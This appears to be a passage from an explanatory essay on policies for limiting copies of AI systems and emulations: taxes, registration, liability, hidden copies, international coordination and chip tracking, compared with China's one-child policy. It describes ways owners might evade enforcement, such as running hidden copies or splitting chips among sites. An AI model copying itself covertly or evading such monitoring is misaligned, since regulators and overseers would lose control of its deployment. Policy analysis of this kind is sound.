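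The tax also has to apply to each hour of chip time rather than to each copy. If owners pay for each copy, they will make fewer copies and run them faster. Data-centre operators could collect an hourly tax along with the rent, but owners could still move their chips to a country with a lower tax.

Land cannot move, and taxing it does not reduce its supply. In the bottom row of the table, the owners' income is 300 higher than under the ban. If the government took half of this gain and divided it among the workers, each would have 2.50, more than under any of the limits. Output stays at 1,200 because the model's capital is fixed. Real investors would build fewer factories if the government taxed the returns, so only a tax on land and other natural resources would leave output unchanged. The main difficulty is valuing the land separately from whatever stands on it.

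A minimum wage of 1.50 for copies would reduce their number to 137, just as the tax does. But the extra 0.50 would go to the copies, or to their owners if the law treats copies as property. For an AI system that somebody owns, a minimum wage is a minimum price for its services, and a company that uses its own copies could avoid it by charging itself nothing. Inspectors would also need to decide how to count hours for a copy that does a hundred hours' work in one. Hanson told io9 that minimum wages might put a jurisdiction at a disadvantage, and that the further they rose above the market level, the more eagerly businesses would evade them by using hidden copies.

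### Registration and liability

Quotas and taxes on copies are hard to enforce without registration, though registration alone does not limit copying. Each running copy could have an identifier that links it to its owner, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. Banks, websites and hosting companies would refuse agents without one. Each identifier would have to belong to a single running copy, because otherwise ten thousand copies could share it. A copy that worked only inside its owner's data centre would never need to show an identifier, so inspectors would have to look for it there. Registration would reduce output only slightly, but it would create a record of what people ask their agents to do.

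Making owners liable for harm limits careless copying more than copying in general. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $1 million of damage, liability adds an average of $100 to its yearly cost, and an owner would not run copies that bring in less than that. Victims would enforce the rule by suing, and insurers would check how owners test and supervise their copies. An owner could evade liability by putting the copies in a subsidiary with no assets, unless the law also required insurance.

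Insurance works well when accidents are independent. An insurer covering a million copies that fail independently could expect about a hundred claims a year and collect enough in premiums to pay them. But identical copies may share a flaw, and if it made them all fail in the same year, the damage would come to a trillion dollars, more than any ordinary insurer could pay.

In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson suggests making all copies of an upload responsible for what any one of them does. Where the penalty is a fine, the copies could buy insurance as a group. Shared responsibility would encourage copies to monitor one another, and a victim would not have to prove which copy was at fault. It would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong and might never have met the offender.

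### Hidden copies and harsh enforcement

Any rule that keeps wages above the cost of running a copy makes hidden copies profitable. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson supposes that an em costs 10 dollars a year to run and the market wage is 100 dollars. People would then be tempted to copy ems against their will into secret computers and torture them into working. He compares this with Russian serfdom. According to the economist Paul Krugman, serfdom developed there mainly in the sixteenth century, when new land became available and landowners wanted to stop wages from rising. Enslaving workers brings little gain when they would work freely for little more than food and shelter.

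If a hidden copy makes a profit of g a year and inspectors have a probability q of finding it each year, breaking the law is profitable unless the fine is more than g/q. With Hanson's figures, g is 90 dollars, so if inspectors find one hidden copy in a hundred each year, the fine has to be more than 9,000 dollars. If the legal wage were only a dollar above the cost, a fine of just over 100 dollars would be enough. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson similarly expects modest enforcement to maintain only modest restrictions. He thinks that without "global and draconian enforcement", a ban or a required endowment would create a sprawling black market.

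He proposes letting wages fall close to subsistence. That would make hidden copies less profitable, but the rules were supposed to prevent wages that low. It might not end forced labour either, since bonded labour persists in parts of South Asia where free workers also earn very little.

The size of the black market depends a lot on the hardware. A million copies, each running on one 400-watt A100 chip, would draw 400 megawatts before cooling, and the electricity company would notice. Ten copies in a basement would be much harder to find. Hanson imagines brain emulations ("ems") so cheap that almost any object might contain one, in which case inspectors would have to look everywhere.

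Bostrom and Shulman accept that society would need to be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest using digital minds as inspectors. An inspector could have full access to a machine, report any crime it found and then discard its memories of everything else. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. Such an inspector would protect privacy far better than a human could, but it wouldn't restrain a government that kept adding to the list of crimes. Wider use of cryptography might also make some activities easier to hide.

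### Countries that refuse to take part

Suppose two countries start with the same output. One restricts copying and grows by 3 per cent a year, while the other allows it and doubles its output every year. After five years, the second economy is almost 28 times as large as the first. It can afford a much bigger army, and its companies can outbid their rivals for chips and energy. Hanson told io9 that if most places were cautious about the first ems, the em economy would flourish in the few that were not, which would soon dominate the world.

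A domestic ban on copies might not protect wages at home. If copies abroad can do a firm's bookkeeping over the internet for a dollar an hour, the ban does little for local bookkeepers unless the government also taxes or blocks the imported service. The European Union has begun to charge for the carbon emitted in making imported goods such as steel and cement. A similar rule for services done by copies would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can inspect a shipment of steel, but a set of accounts looks the same whether a person or a copy prepared it.

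Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that people could avoid certain very bad long-term outcomes of evolution only by taking control of it, and that this would require a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. The argument applies to copying because a limit can prevent the Malthusian trap for good only if it covers everybody and lasts. If every country but one limits copying, the population keeps growing in that one. If all countries limit it but cannot stop a few groups from multiplying anyway, those groups eventually outnumber everyone else. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* explains that all singletons can solve global coordination problems, but that a singleton need not be a world government.

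A power able to enforce a limit on copying everywhere would be dangerous. It would need access to every computer and the means to overrule any country, and it could use these to silence its critics. People living under a bad national government can sometimes flee or get help from abroad, but under a bad global power they could do neither. If it chose the wrong limit, there would be no other society to compare it with. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a similar danger in groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups could help solve global coordination problems, but they could also increase the risk that somebody overrides human values.

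Countries have occasionally solved a global problem without creating such a power. Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals which damage the ozone layer. It succeeded partly because few companies made the chemicals and members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty. Few companies make advanced chips either, so a treaty on compute might work similarly while that remains true. But industry found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, whereas a country that gave up copying could lose most of its future growth. A treaty might therefore hold for decades and still not meet Bostrom's condition that the limit should last.

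### China's one-child policy

China's one-child policy is the largest attempt so far to limit human reproduction by law. It began around 1980 and ended in 2015, when the government announced that all couples could have two children. Local officials issued birth permits, and their careers depended on meeting targets. Couples who broke the rules could lose their jobs or face fines of several years' income.

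The effect of China's one-child policy on births is disputed. Chinese women had nearly six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979, so most of the decline came before the policy, during a campaign for later marriage and smaller families. Fertility stayed above two children per woman for most of the 1980s, partly because the government soon allowed many rural couples a second child if the first was a girl. Officials have claimed that China's birth limits prevented 400 million births. The demographer Wang Feng and others consider this far too high, since fertility also fell steeply in countries such as Thailand that had no such limit. When China relaxed the policy, births rose briefly and then fell to about 9 million in 2023, around half the number in 2016. By then, most couples did not want more children than the old rule had allowed.

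Enforcement of China's one-child policy was often brutal. In 1983 doctors carried out about 20 million sterilisations and 14 million abortions, many of them under pressure from officials. Some parents hid their children. The 2010 census found about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born outside the quota. Unregistered people had trouble attending school or getting medical care. Rich parents could have more children and pay the fine. The film director Zhang Yimou paid about 7.5 million yuan for three unauthorised children.

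Parents in China responded to the one-child policy by choosing which child to have. Many wanted a son, and by the mid-2000s there were about 120 newborn boys for every 100 girls, mostly because couples aborted female foetuses. Owners allowed only a few copies of an AI system would probably choose just as carefully, running the most capable model they had on the fastest hardware they could afford.

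A limit on AI copies would be easier to enforce than China's one-child policy in some ways and harder in others. Refusing a company more chips does not violate anyone's body, so a government could be strict without the policy's worst abuses, although deleting unauthorised copies would be a serious matter if they were conscious. Regulators can also control the supply of chips, whereas parents need nothing that a state can ration so easily. But copying is harder to detect, because neighbours notice a pregnancy months before the birth, while a company can start a thousand copies in an afternoon without anyone outside seeing them. The pressure on the limit would also persist, whereas pressure on the one-child policy faded as Chinese couples came to want small families.

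### What governments can already measure

No government appears to have proposed a limit on the number of AI agents. Existing rules cover training, chips and companies, and some of them could become part of a system for limiting copies.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered American developers to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 H100 chips. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union still requires developers to notify the Commission about models above its own training threshold. Training thresholds are a poor basis for limiting copies, because a developer reports a model once and may then run any number of copies. The American rule on clusters was closer to what a compute cap would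 need, but a company could have stayed below the threshold by dividing its chips among several smaller sites.

Chip tracking would help to find those sites. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025 to stop AI chips being smuggled to China, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This gives only a rough location. A regulator enforcing a compute cap could use it to check an owner's list of chips, but would need other evidence of what each chip was running.

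Identifiers for agents are at an earlier stage. In October 2025, Visa introduced a system that lets online shops recognise approved shopping agents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on standards for agent identity in early 2026. These schemes mainly establish whom an agent acts for and what it may do. To support a quota, they would also have to identify each copy separately and record when it starts and stops.

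From 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised product liability rules will treat software as a product. People will be able to claim compensation from the manufacturer when defective software injures them or damages their property, without having to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The rules do not limit how many copies a company may sell or run, but each additional copy of a defective system could expose the company to more claims.
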